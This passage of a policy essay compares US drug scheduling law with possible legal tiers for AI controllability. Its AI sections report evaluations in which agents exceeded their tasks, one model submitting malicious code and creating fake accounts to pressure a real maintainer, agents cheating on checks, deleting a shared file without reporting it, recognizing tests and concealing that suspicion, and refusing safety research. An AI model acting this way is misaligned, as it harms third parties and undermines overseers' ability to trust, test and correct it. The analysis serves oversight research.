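DEA also reasons by comparison when it makes the legal finding. When it put MDMA (ecstasy) in Schedule I in the 1980s, a challenger objected that the agency had given no standard for a "high" potential for abuse. In 1987 a federal appeals court acknowledged this but, as Kreit recounts, upheld the finding on abuse because MDMA was close in structure and action to MDA and other drugs already in Schedule I or II.

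A drug's similarity to a known drug is better evidence of its family than of how much potential for abuse it has. The receptor tests and drug discrimination studies behind DEA's 2026 rule on five designer benzodiazepines are persuasive evidence that the drugs act like diazepam. But diazepam is in Schedule IV, which requires a finding of low potential for abuse relative to Schedule III, and DEA concluded that the five drugs had a high potential for abuse. Their high potency and record of abuse could justify the higher level, but DEA does not explain in the rule how much more potential for abuse they have than diazepam, or how much would count as high.

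The official descriptions of the older drugs do not help. Filter's *Congress Poised to Schedule Xylazine, Because Otherwise the DEA Will Do It* cites benzodiazepines as an example of inconsistent scheduling, since DEA itself describes them as having a high potential for abuse. Courts have seldom had to examine how DEA ranks drugs by abuse potential, because DEA treats the medical-use finding as the main reason for putting a drug in Schedule I.

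### Toxicity, dependence and total harm

Abuse potential is easy to confuse with toxicity, dependence and total social harm. Toxicity is the damage a given dose does to the body. An overdose of acetaminophen (Tylenol) can destroy the liver, but the drug gives no high and is not scheduled. Dependence means a person has trouble stopping, because of withdrawal symptoms or a compulsion to continue. Some antidepressants cause withdrawal although hardly anyone takes them for pleasure, while LSD causes little physical dependence. Total social harm also depends on how many people use a drug, which is one reason expert panels have ranked alcohol as more harmful than heroin.

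Officials have confused the number of people who use marijuana with its potential for abuse. When the DEA refused to reschedule marijuana in 2016, it inferred a high potential for abuse largely from the number of people who used it. It also cited 455,668 emergency department visits involving marijuana in 2011, compared with 258,482 involving heroin. In a 2023 evaluation, HHS instead divided the number of visits involving each drug by the number of people who had used it in the past year. Kreit reports these rates, along with similar rates for cases in a national poison database.

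| Drug | Schedule at the time | Emergency visits per 100,000 users | Poison cases per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | I | 46,281 | 7,201 |
| Cocaine | II | 7,119 | 389 |
| Ketamine | III | Not given | 227 |
| Benzodiazepines | IV | Not given | 139 |
| Marijuana | I | 1,529 | 70 |
| Alcohol | None; excluded from the Act | 1,715 | Not given |

Without marijuana, the poison rates follow the same order as the schedules. This somewhat supports the idea that drugs can be ranked, but there are only four entries, and the rates reflect toxicity as well as the desire to take a drug. Surveys also tend to miss heavy heroin users, which makes heroin's rates look higher than they are.

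HHS concluded that marijuana had a lower potential for abuse than drugs in Schedules I and II. It used the same four tests from the 1960s that it had used in 2016 to support the opposite conclusion. The main change was that it now gave more weight to harm per user than to the number of users. Harm per user is the better measure for comparing drugs, because a popular drug can cause many emergency room visits without being especially risky for each user. But the CSA does not require officials to use this measure, and a later evaluation could go back to emphasizing the number of users.

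### One molecule in two schedules

GHB is a sedative that people have taken as a party drug and criminals have used to drug victims. Its sodium salt, sodium oxybate, is also a narcolepsy medicine, sold as Xyrem. In 2000 Congress directed that GHB go into Schedule I and that any FDA-approved product containing it go into Schedule III, although the active molecule is the same. The FDA approved Xyrem two years later.

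Medical use explains why the product is not in Schedule I, but not why it is in Schedule III instead of II. Schedule II is for medicines with a high potential for abuse, so placing the product in Schedule III implies that its potential for abuse is lower than that of GHB in general. In 1999, HHS had similarly advised that GHB used under an authorized research protocol had an abuse potential typical of Schedule IV.

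The difference lies in the controls around the product. A restricted program enrolls Xyrem patients and their doctors and ships the drug from a certified pharmacy, so little of it is likely to be diverted. Those controls would not change how a rat or a human volunteer responded to the drug. People who divert Xyrem can still face Schedule I penalties, despite its lower schedule.

Marijuana became a second example in April 2026, when the acting Attorney General moved it to Schedule III if it was in an FDA-approved product or covered by a state medical license. All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I. In both cases the government classified a substance together with the conditions of its supply. This is closer to the Oxford group's approach to AI, which lets safeguards lower a system's tier, than to the Future of Life Institute's count of properties, which does not. Classifying Xyrem this way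 works as long as the drug stays within its restricted program, but outside the program its molecule is no safer than street GHB's.

### Xylazine and the unwritten definition

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on drug scheduling on September 23, 2026. According to The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026), FDA officials told GAO that FDA had never defined "potential for abuse" and that staff relied on "professional judgment". GAO also found that neither FDA nor DEA had written procedures for evaluating substances, and warned that this could make future decisions less consistent.

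FDA and DEA defended the practice. Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America Was Never Actually Defined* (2026) reports that FDA thought evaluations differed so much that a written policy might not fit, and that its staff learn the method from one another. DEA answered that the statute was clear and its scientists were well qualified. Both agencies nevertheless accepted GAO's recommendations.

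FDA's reply is partly persuasive, because a manual that gave fixed weights to the eight factors could easily misjudge a drug that was dangerous in an unusual way. The agencies' decisions have also been consistent in that DEA followed HHS's recommendation in all 84 cases that reached a final decision between 2020 and 2025. *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (Hasse, 2026) gives the same figure. But two agencies that rely on the same comparisons can agree and both be wrong. FDA could also define "high" without fixing the weight of each piece of evidence.

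FDA officials told GAO that the missing definition causes problems when a substance does not clearly resemble anything on the schedules. Their example was xylazine, a sedative that FDA has approved only for animals. Drug suppliers mix it into illicit fentanyl, and users can develop severe wounds. By April 2026 it was in nearly a quarter of the US fentanyl supply, according to The Regulatory Review's *Congress Stalls, Xylazine Spreads* (2026).

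Xylazine is clearly harmful, but it is much less clear that people want to take it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that wanted Congress to wait for the scientific review, argues in *Drug Scheduling Decisions Must Follow the Science* that xylazine is unlikely to be misused on its own. Most people who take it do not seek it out and may not know it is in their drugs, and many try to avoid it. Its closest pharmacological relatives include clonidine, a blood-pressure medicine that is not a controlled substance.

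The four tests from the 1960s therefore give mixed results. People are taking xylazine in dangerous amounts, and any leakage from veterinary supply would count as diversion. But someone who swallows or injects it unknowingly is hardly taking it on their own initiative, and xylazine does not act like a listed drug. Even if the first test is enough to justify control, none of the four indicates which schedule xylazine belongs in. A drug-liking study would not help much either, because it measures a drug's appeal, and many users are trying to avoid xylazine.

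HHS took three years to answer DEA's request for an evaluation of xylazine, and DEA had still not finished its own review in spring 2026. The delay is weak evidence against the criterion, because HHS also took 39 months to evaluate the five benzodiazepines, which had obvious comparators. DEA could put the benzodiazepines in Schedule I while it waited, but doing the same with xylazine would have taken it away from veterinarians. Filter reports that a witness for the veterinarians' national association told Congress that xylazine was the only viable option for sedating cattle. Officials needed to choose a level of control, and the criterion offers the least guidance on that choice.

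Suvorexant was also new, but its effects were familiar enough to compare with another sleeping pill's. Xylazine was harder to classify because it lacked the usual link between wanting a drug and being harmed by it. An AI regulator could likewise classify a new coding agent by comparing it with agents it had already assessed, even without a precise definition of controllability. It would have much less basis for comparison with the first system that escaped control in an unfamiliar way. It would also start with fewer known cases than DEA, which inherited lists that Congress filled in 1970 with drugs doctors and police already knew.

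## Controllability: what a legal criterion would have to measure

An AI regulator would have few known cases to compare a system against, so it would need a law that defines controllability. The term generally means that people can reliably direct, limit, correct and stop a system, but that does not specify how to measure controllability or rank systems by it. The evidence from 2026 suggests that evaluators can partly do both, but it also shows a difficulty that does not arise in drug testing.

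### Capability, alignment and misuse

Capability is what a system can do. It affects control, because a system too weak to get past a barrier is easy to contain. But two systems of similar capability can differ widely in how well they follow their instructions.

Alignment concerns what a system aims at. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, defines it as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". Good alignment makes control easier, but people can also control a badly aligned system by running it on a sealed computer and checking its work. A system could also do exactly what its developer would want and still be uncontrollable if nobody could stop it. The institute treats alignment and control separately in its own work, and holds that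 a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

Security against misuse is about whether outsiders can use a system for harmful ends. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) summarizes an August 2026 statement in which UK AISI said that harm can come from deliberate misuse, but also from agents that "take unintended action beyond their authorized scope". Only the unintended action is a failure of control, because a misused model does what its user asks.

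Refusals make controllability harder to measure. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to help with the research. A refusal is a loss of control for the researcher giving the order, but it may be an intended result of the developer's control if the developer trained the model to turn down certain requests. A statute would therefore have to specify whose instructions count, and whose prevail when the developer, the deployer and the user disagree.

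### Five parts a statute could name

Controllability is too broad to test directly, but lawmakers could break it into parts that evaluators can test.

| Part | What officials would have to establish | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Follows limits | The system keeps to its instructions even when breaking them would help it finish the task | Share of test runs in which it breaks a rule |
| Observable | People can find out what it did and why, in time to act | Share of planted violations that monitors catch, and how quickly |
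| Correctable | New instructions or retraining change its behavior, and the change lasts | Violation rate before and after the correction |
| Stoppable | An authorized person can halt it, including any copies | Time from the order to a complete halt |
| Contained | It cannot copy itself or its weights to computers where it has no permission to run | Success rate when evaluators set it to copy itself or leave a test environment |

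Tests exist for some of these. UK AISI, for example, has built one benchmark for self-replication and another for escaping a sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted software.

The parts of controllability depend on one another. On July 25, 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing began taking unauthorized actions against real people on the internet. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. Sponsors of a bipartisan US bill called the AI Kill Switch Act said the findings made their bill more urgent, according to Callahan's *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. But the institute could already switch its agents off, so a faster switch would have made little difference without faster detection.

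The parts also do not add up to a single scale. An open-weight model might respect every limit in testing, yet nobody could recall it after release. A model that runs only on its developer's servers might break rules often, but the developer could shut it down in minutes. Which is harder to control depends on how much weight a legislature gives each part, unless one system is at least as good as the other on all five. The legislature could rank systems by their worst part, combine the scores by a formula, or attach separate duties to each part. Separate duties would probably fit the evidence best, since a system that is hard to observe needs different safeguards from one that can spread. They would also make the scheme less like the drug schedules, in which a single placement determines nearly everything.

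### Legal definitions of loss of control

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out how developers can show they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess, and defines it as the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in goals.

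The International AI Safety Report (2026), an evidence review by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets a higher threshold. It describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

The two definitions could classify the same event in opposite ways. UK AISI's agents went outside their task, but staff were able to end the test. On a literal reading of the EU definition, losing any one of the three abilities could be enough, so the episode would arguably count. It would not count under the international definition, because the institute regained control easily. Neither text specifies how reliable "reliably" is or how high a cost is extreme. The EU wording could cover many everyday failures of software agents. The international wording describes a disaster that has already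 happened, so a law that used it to separate tiers would still need a way to judge how close a system is to that point.

### The same weights in different settings

The same model can be easy to control in one setting and impossible to control in another. Inside a monitored laboratory, staff can restrict its network access, read its logs and halt it. Once the developer sells access to it, far more people give it instructions and connect it to their own tools, though the developer can still monitor its use and withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model unobserved and retrain it to ignore its limits. A capability that appears in the first setting may soon be available in the last. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

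The July test combined a capable model with weak external controls. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the test deliberately allowed open internet access and ran with some safety filters off because the institute wanted to see what the models could do. Anthropic similarly said that the safeguards on its released products would have added a layer of defense against the incidents in its own security tests.

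Even a model's tendency to follow rules changes with its surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated in 94% of cases after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. The rate was still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% among those with a cheating neighbor and 2% among the rest. An evaluator who tested these agents one at a time would have put them in too low a tier for work in teams.

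Evaluators have begun to take the setting into account. UK AISI, for example, ties each safety case to a particular training or deployment context. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that assessing a whole company at regular intervals looks much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing one model when it goes on sale.

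US law puts GHB in one schedule and the medicine made from it in another. A law on AI could similarly classify a model together with its conditions of use, but this would be difficult because it would require so many decisions. DEA finished 84 scheduling cases between 2020 and 2025, whereas a company can give an agent new tools or permissions in an afternoon. Officials would have to decide which changes are large enough to reopen a classification.

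### Gray Swan's ranking

The clearest evidence that AI systems can be ranked comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents based on 20 models cheat while doing ordinary tasks, and Gray Swan files the results under "Loss of control". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the company tested each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and ran every variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

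| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also did badly, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Developers cannot withdraw these models.

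The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest on the same scenarios, a difference that is hard to explain as noise. This counts against sorting systems by capability alone, because all seven models would probably fall in the same tier under the Future of Life Institute's count of properties, and the model with the lowest rate is among the most capable.

But the score has gaps as a basis for legal tiers. It mainly covers the first of the five parts, following limits. Because it is an average, it also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2. Customers could easily work around a fault confined to one kind of task, but not one that might appear in any task. The average also doesn't distinguish a deleted file from something much worse.

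Evaluators also have trouble counting how often AI agents cheat. They usually rely on human inspection or on another AI model as judge, and both can be unreliable (Efroni, 2026). *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants loopholes in its tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. UK AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own cyber tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its figures show what its tools detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

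*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of all passes involved cheating when the instructions did not forbid it. An earlier NIST audit found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. The two audits covered different models and used different denominators, so the true gap is uncertain, but a regulator relying on the earlier figure could have treated cheating as negligible. Kouremetis also tested whether instructions could reduce cheating. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased cheating in four of the models.

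### The UK incident and its follow-up

In its July test, UK AISI asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet in 122 attempts, according to the institute's technical report, as quoted by Willison, a software developer. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs.

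In October the institute published a follow-up conducted entirely in simulation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first replayed the incident from just before the malicious submission. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model carried forward, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task.

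Interviewing a model is therefore a poor way to find out what it will do. Five of the other six models in this experiment showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though its size depended on the wording of the question. The researchers then put an explicit order not to attack in a summary, and Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs (12%). An order that fails this often is a weak safeguard on its own, though the result may understate how well correction works in practice, because an operator would normally put such an order in the main instructions.

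The second experiment tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rates for Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 were 1% or lower.

A low rate can have different causes. Most of the models that held back usually wrote in their reasoning that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5, which never delivered an attack, mainly cited practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in the runs where they stopped short. If those stated reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5's score of zero reflects its ability more than its willingness, and a more skilled model with the same tendencies could score much higher. A regulator who looked only at the rates would put GPT-5.5 in the same tier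 as Opus 5.5, which also scored zero but apparently for a different reason.

### Systems that can recognize a test

The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently say whether the newer models had improved or only become better at recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

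Test awareness can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model may behave better than it would in real use if it recognizes that its conduct is being tested, or worse if it concludes that its surroundings are fake and treats the targets as part of a game. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate could overstate the rate in real use. The institute still treats such behavior as important evidence because, in July, Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated. When the researchers asked models whether the maintainer was real, they counted 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that he was not.

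Evaluators cannot solve the problem just by discarding runs in which a model mentions a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of an early version called Mythos Preview. They found signs in about 29% of transcripts that it suspected a test but didn't say so.

An AI model may detect that it is being tested, a problem drug officials have never faced with a molecule. Human drug studies use secrecy to guard against the effects of volunteers' expectations, but the drug itself acts the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Laboratory findings about a drug can still mislead, since people outside the laboratory take different doses and mix substances, but officials can study those differences one at a time. With a model, the difference between the laboratory and the outside world may itself change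 the result.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a better precedent than any drug, because their software recognized official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Regulators responded by testing more cars on the road. The AI equivalent is to monitor systems in real use, where they are less likely to behave differently because of a test. But if a law requires approval before release, regulators need evidence earlier. They could let a developer use a closely monitored system in-house before allowing wider release, much as companies test a new medicine on small groups first. That would help only if the system behaved the same way after release, when it might have more freedom and less supervision.

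### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic assesses the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated this risk as low, up from very low in the previous edition. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training.

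METR also called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

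If METR is right about the cause, the low rating is little evidence of controllability. A system can be safe because people control it well or because it cannot yet do much damage, and only the first kind of safety is likely to last as models improve. A regulator who placed Anthropic's models in a mild tier because their overall risk was low would be classifying them partly by their limited capabilities. The placement could become wrong with the next model, even if the company's safeguards stayed the same. Drug officials can rely on a finding for longer because diazepam does not become stronger over time.

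### Full control and graded assurance

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that any test could establish whether a very advanced system is controllable. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that people cannot fully control an AI much more intelligent than they are, and that the burden of proof is on those who believe otherwise.

Yampolskiy begins by asking what control would mean, using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under what he calls aligned control, it infers that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to one. Under delegated control, it acts on its own assessment of what is best for the passenger, without waiting for orders. Each step from explicit to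 delegated control gives people more protection from their own bad orders but less say. Yampolskiy concludes that no type of control offers both complete safety and complete control.

He adds a logical puzzle about explicit control. If someone orders a system to disobey, it fails to carry out the order whether it obeys or not. He also draws on results from computer science, such as Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has a given behavior. Finally, he argues that people cannot predict every action of a system smarter than they are, since being able to do so would make them equally smart.

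The puzzle matters little to lawmakers, because it shows only that no system can carry out every conceivable order, and a statute needs a system to carry out only certain orders, such as an order to stop. Rice's theorem is also limited. It rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program they designed to make such proofs possible. Today's neural networks are not designed that way. The tension between obedience and judgment is his most practical point, and the Claude models that refused to help with safety research are a mild example of it.

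The usual reply is that society does not demand full control of anything. Nuclear regulators, for example, accept a reactor if the estimated risk of a meltdown is low enough. AI developers have begun to argue the same way. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's August 2026 report divides its case into separate claims and grades each one. It rates hidden misalignment that is both severe and pervasive as "very unlikely", but some other claims as only "somewhat" likely. This lets a critic dispute one step without rejecting the whole argument. The report lists test awareness among the limits of its evidence.

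Graded assurance is a better model for a statute than proof. If Yampolskiy is right, a law that licensed only systems with proven controllability would amount to a ban on the most advanced ones. But small failure rates add up when agents work at scale. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 0.8% of the situations where it has an incentive to, and that the failures are independent. The chance of at least one violation in 100 such situations is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. That may be acceptable for a coding agent whose mistakes people can find and undo. Yampolskiy is concerned with systems that could do irreversible harm and would have to stay safe indefinitely, through every upgrade. Nuclear regulators have decades of operating records from reactors that do not learn, but no comparable record exists for these systems. The case for letting such a system operate would have to be far stronger than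 the case METR found in Anthropic's report, where the main reassurance was that the models could not yet do enough damage.

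## Scientific review: who evaluates and how far the finding binds

METR could examine Anthropic's risk rating only because the company cooperated, and no law required anyone to act on METR's conclusions. A legal system of AI tiers would need evaluators whose access and influence did not depend on the companies they assess. US drug law gives the evaluator's role to HHS. In recent years DEA has followed HHS's advice in every completed case, but the two agencies have disagreed about how far the law requires DEA to do so.

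### How HHS and DEA divide the work

The Senate's version of the CSA would have let the Attorney General schedule drugs after taking only the "advice" of the health secretary. Members of the House, health officials and scientists objected that scheduling depended mostly on medical expertise, which the Justice Department lacked. *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), describes how the House changed the bill. The House replaced the secretary's advice with recommendations that bind the Attorney General on "scientific and medical matters". It also required the secretary to recommend a schedule and let the secretary stop the Attorney General from controlling a drug at all. These changes became law.

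The eight statutory factors reflect this compromise. HHS considers five of them in full, including the drug's pharmacological effects and the risk of dependence. It considers only the scientific and medical aspects of the other three, which are abuse potential, the pattern of abuse and the significance of abuse. Congress thought these three rested mainly on law-enforcement evidence. HHS therefore has only a partial role in assessing abuse potential, the criterion that matters most for scheduling.

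The Controlled Substance Staff, a specialist group at FDA, analyzes the evidence and drafts HHS's recommendation. HHS can veto a proposal to control a drug, but it cannot make DEA control one.

### The 2024 opinion

The question of how far HHS's findings bind DEA became urgent in August 2023, when HHS recommended moving marijuana from Schedule I to Schedule III. HHS had concluded that marijuana had an accepted medical use under a test more lenient than DEA's. HHS maintained that its scientific findings bound DEA until the final rule, while DEA said they bound it only at the start, because once rulemaking opens it must consider whatever evidence people submit. The Attorney General asked OLC, whose legal advice executive agencies normally follow, to settle the dispute.

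OLC gave different answers for different kinds of conclusion.

| What HHS concludes | Before DEA publishes a proposed rule | After DEA publishes a proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific and medical findings, such as whether credible studies support a treatment | Binding | "Significant deference" |
| The drug has, or lacks, a currently accepted medical use | Not binding | Not binding |
| DEA should not control the drug | DEA may not control it | DEA may not control it |

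OLC reasoned that whether a drug has an accepted medical use is partly a legal judgment, because it can depend on facts that need no scientific training to assess, such as how many states allow doctors to recommend the drug. The statute also expressly gives binding force to a recommendation against control, but does not mention HHS's conclusion on medical use.

OLC found it harder to decide how long HHS's findings bind DEA. Its opinion calls the question close and the statute "unquestionably hard to parse" on this point. The deciding factor was the requirement for formal rulemaking, in which any participant can submit scientific evidence and the agency must rule on the whole record. If HHS's findings were still binding at that stage, DEA would have to ignore part of the record. But the word "binding" would mean little if DEA could discard the findings as soon as it published a proposal. OLC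 therefore concluded that the findings stop binding DEA once rulemaking begins, but that DEA must still give them significant deference and may never assess the science from scratch.

Suppose HHS finds that a drug causes little dependence, and a witness at the hearing presents a new study showing severe withdrawal. DEA may consider the study, but it has to start from HHS's finding. OLC does not specify how strong the study would have to be to overcome that finding, which leaves much open to dispute when the agencies disagree.

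DEA won on timing and HHS won on other points, though The Regulatory Review's *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?* (2026) summarizes the outcome as a win for DEA. OLC found DEA's test for medical use too narrow and accepted the HHS test as sufficient. It also rejected DEA's position, taken in two 2021 rules, that HHS's findings bound DEA on only three of the eight factors. OLC's advice does not bind courts, and in 2026 the judge hearing the marijuana case asked the parties to brief him on the opinion's binding effect.

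### Agreement, missing procedures and delay

DEA acted on 208 substances between 2020 and 2025, according to GAO's September 2026 report. The law required DEA to obtain an HHS evaluation for 95 of them, and it did so every time. In the 84 of those cases that were completed, DEA's decision always matched HHS's recommendation.

This is good evidence that DEA follows HHS's advice when it has to ask for it. However, the law did not require an evaluation for the other 113 substances, more than half of the total. Temporary orders, for example, do not need one. Many of the 84 were also probably easy cases, like the five designer benzodiazepines, which closely resembled older drugs.

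The perfect record of agreement also doesn't show which agency influenced the other. DEA may have deferred to HHS's scientists, or HHS may have accepted the case that DEA sent with its request.

GAO found gaps in the agencies' written procedures that make it harder for an outsider to check whether HHS reached its view independently. DEA has no policy that assigns roles within its Diversion Control Division, which handles scheduling, for any of the four routes it uses. Bureaucracy Times reports that FDA's agreement with the National Institute on Drug Abuse on how the two consult each other is more than forty years old and refers to FDA offices that no longer exist.

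Opponents of a decision can also use missing procedures to challenge it. Six days after GAO published its report, a DEA judge paused the marijuana proceeding at the request of three parties who opposed rescheduling, while he considered whether to admit the report as evidence. Hasse notes that GAO had made no finding about marijuana.

Delay is the clearer failure. The CSA requires HHS to answer DEA "within a reasonable time" but sets no deadline, and HHS took three years to evaluate xylazine. According to Filter, supporters of a bill in Congress to place the drug in Schedule III were pushing for about as long. Congress can schedule a drug without scientific findings, so a reviewer that takes too long may lose its say in the decision.

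### Should an enforcement agency decide?

DEA both investigates drug crime and classifies drugs. Marks (2025), in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, argues that law enforcement has taken over decisions that Congress meant for health experts. He reads the CSA as giving each agency its own exclusive powers. On this reading, HHS has a "control veto", which everyone accepts, and a "scheduling veto", because its binding findings can rule out some schedules. For example, if HHS found as a scientific matter that a drug had a low potential for abuse, DEA could not put it in a schedule that requires a high one.

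Marks blames HHS as well as DEA. He argues that HHS often adopts DEA's findings and proposals instead of balancing them, and that courts have let it. In the 1987 case on MDMA, a federal appeals court treated HHS's failure to carry out its duties properly as harmless error. The Supreme Court took a view closer to his in 2006. It held that the CSA leaves medical judgments to the health secretary, and stopped the Attorney General from using the Act to prevent Oregon doctors from prescribing drugs for assisted suicide.

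He would keep DEA in scheduling, but he argues that HHS should use the powers it already has and that DEA should confine itself to nonscientific questions. Other scholars have gone further and asked why DEA, rather than FDA, should regulate these drugs. In *Fixing the controlled substance quota system*, Wosinska makes a similar case for moving responsibility for production limits from DEA to FDA.

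DEA has a reasonable case for its role. The statute makes the Attorney General responsible for the final findings, and someone has to weigh evidence that arrives after HHS has finished. DEA also knows more than HHS about trafficking, seizures and leaks from legal supply, which are part of the evidence on abuse.

The argument about expertise is the weakest of these, because the DEA could supply evidence on trafficking without making the decision. The argument about late evidence is stronger, because any system that allows a public hearing needs an official who can revise the first scientific finding. However, that official does not have to work for an agency that makes arrests.

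DEA may have restrained itself more than the law required. According to a 1980 article on DEA's scheduling policy, cited by Marks, the agency might choose a milder schedule than HHS recommended but would not choose a stricter one. Such a policy protects the reviewers only as long as the agency's leaders keep it.

### WHO's expert committee and the vote of states

International drug law separates scientific review from the final decision more sharply. The World Health Organization (WHO) convenes the Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, whose members serve as individual specialists, not government delegates. The committee reviews a substance and recommends whether and how to control it. The 53 states on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs then vote. The 1961 convention, which covers drugs such as heroin, cocaine and cannabis, requires a simple majority, while the 1971 convention, which covers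 LSD, stimulants and sedatives, requires two-thirds.

The 1971 convention makes WHO's assessments "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", wording close to that of the CSA. But states may also consider economic, social, legal and administrative factors, so they can accept WHO's science and still vote against its recommendation. When they do add a drug, the US health department (HHS) must first consult the Attorney General and determine whether existing US controls already meet the treaty's requirements, as DEA explains in its rules.

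WHO's recent review of coca leaf shows how much the committee's recommendation depends on the test it has to apply. Many people in the Andes chew the leaf or drink it as tea. It is in Schedule I of the 1961 convention, alongside cocaine, which traffickers extract from it. Bolivia asked for a review in 2023, with support from Colombia. The background research found little evidence that using the leaf itself seriously harms public health. In December 2025 the committee nevertheless recommended leaving it in Schedule I, mainly because people can easily turn it into cocaine. Because the committee proposed no change, the states had nothing new to adopt.

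The 1961 convention allows a substance to be controlled if it can be converted into a listed drug, even if the substance itself is fairly mild. Governments could not instruct the committee, but it still had to apply this test rather than one based on the leaf's own effects. AI legislators would face a similar choice over an open-weight model that behaves well on release but is easy to retrain. If the law classified models by what users could turn them into, even a sympathetic panel of experts would probably have to place this one in a strict tier.

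The coca review also took more than two years, so slow review is not unique to HHS or to the tension between health officials and police.

### Britain's duty to consult

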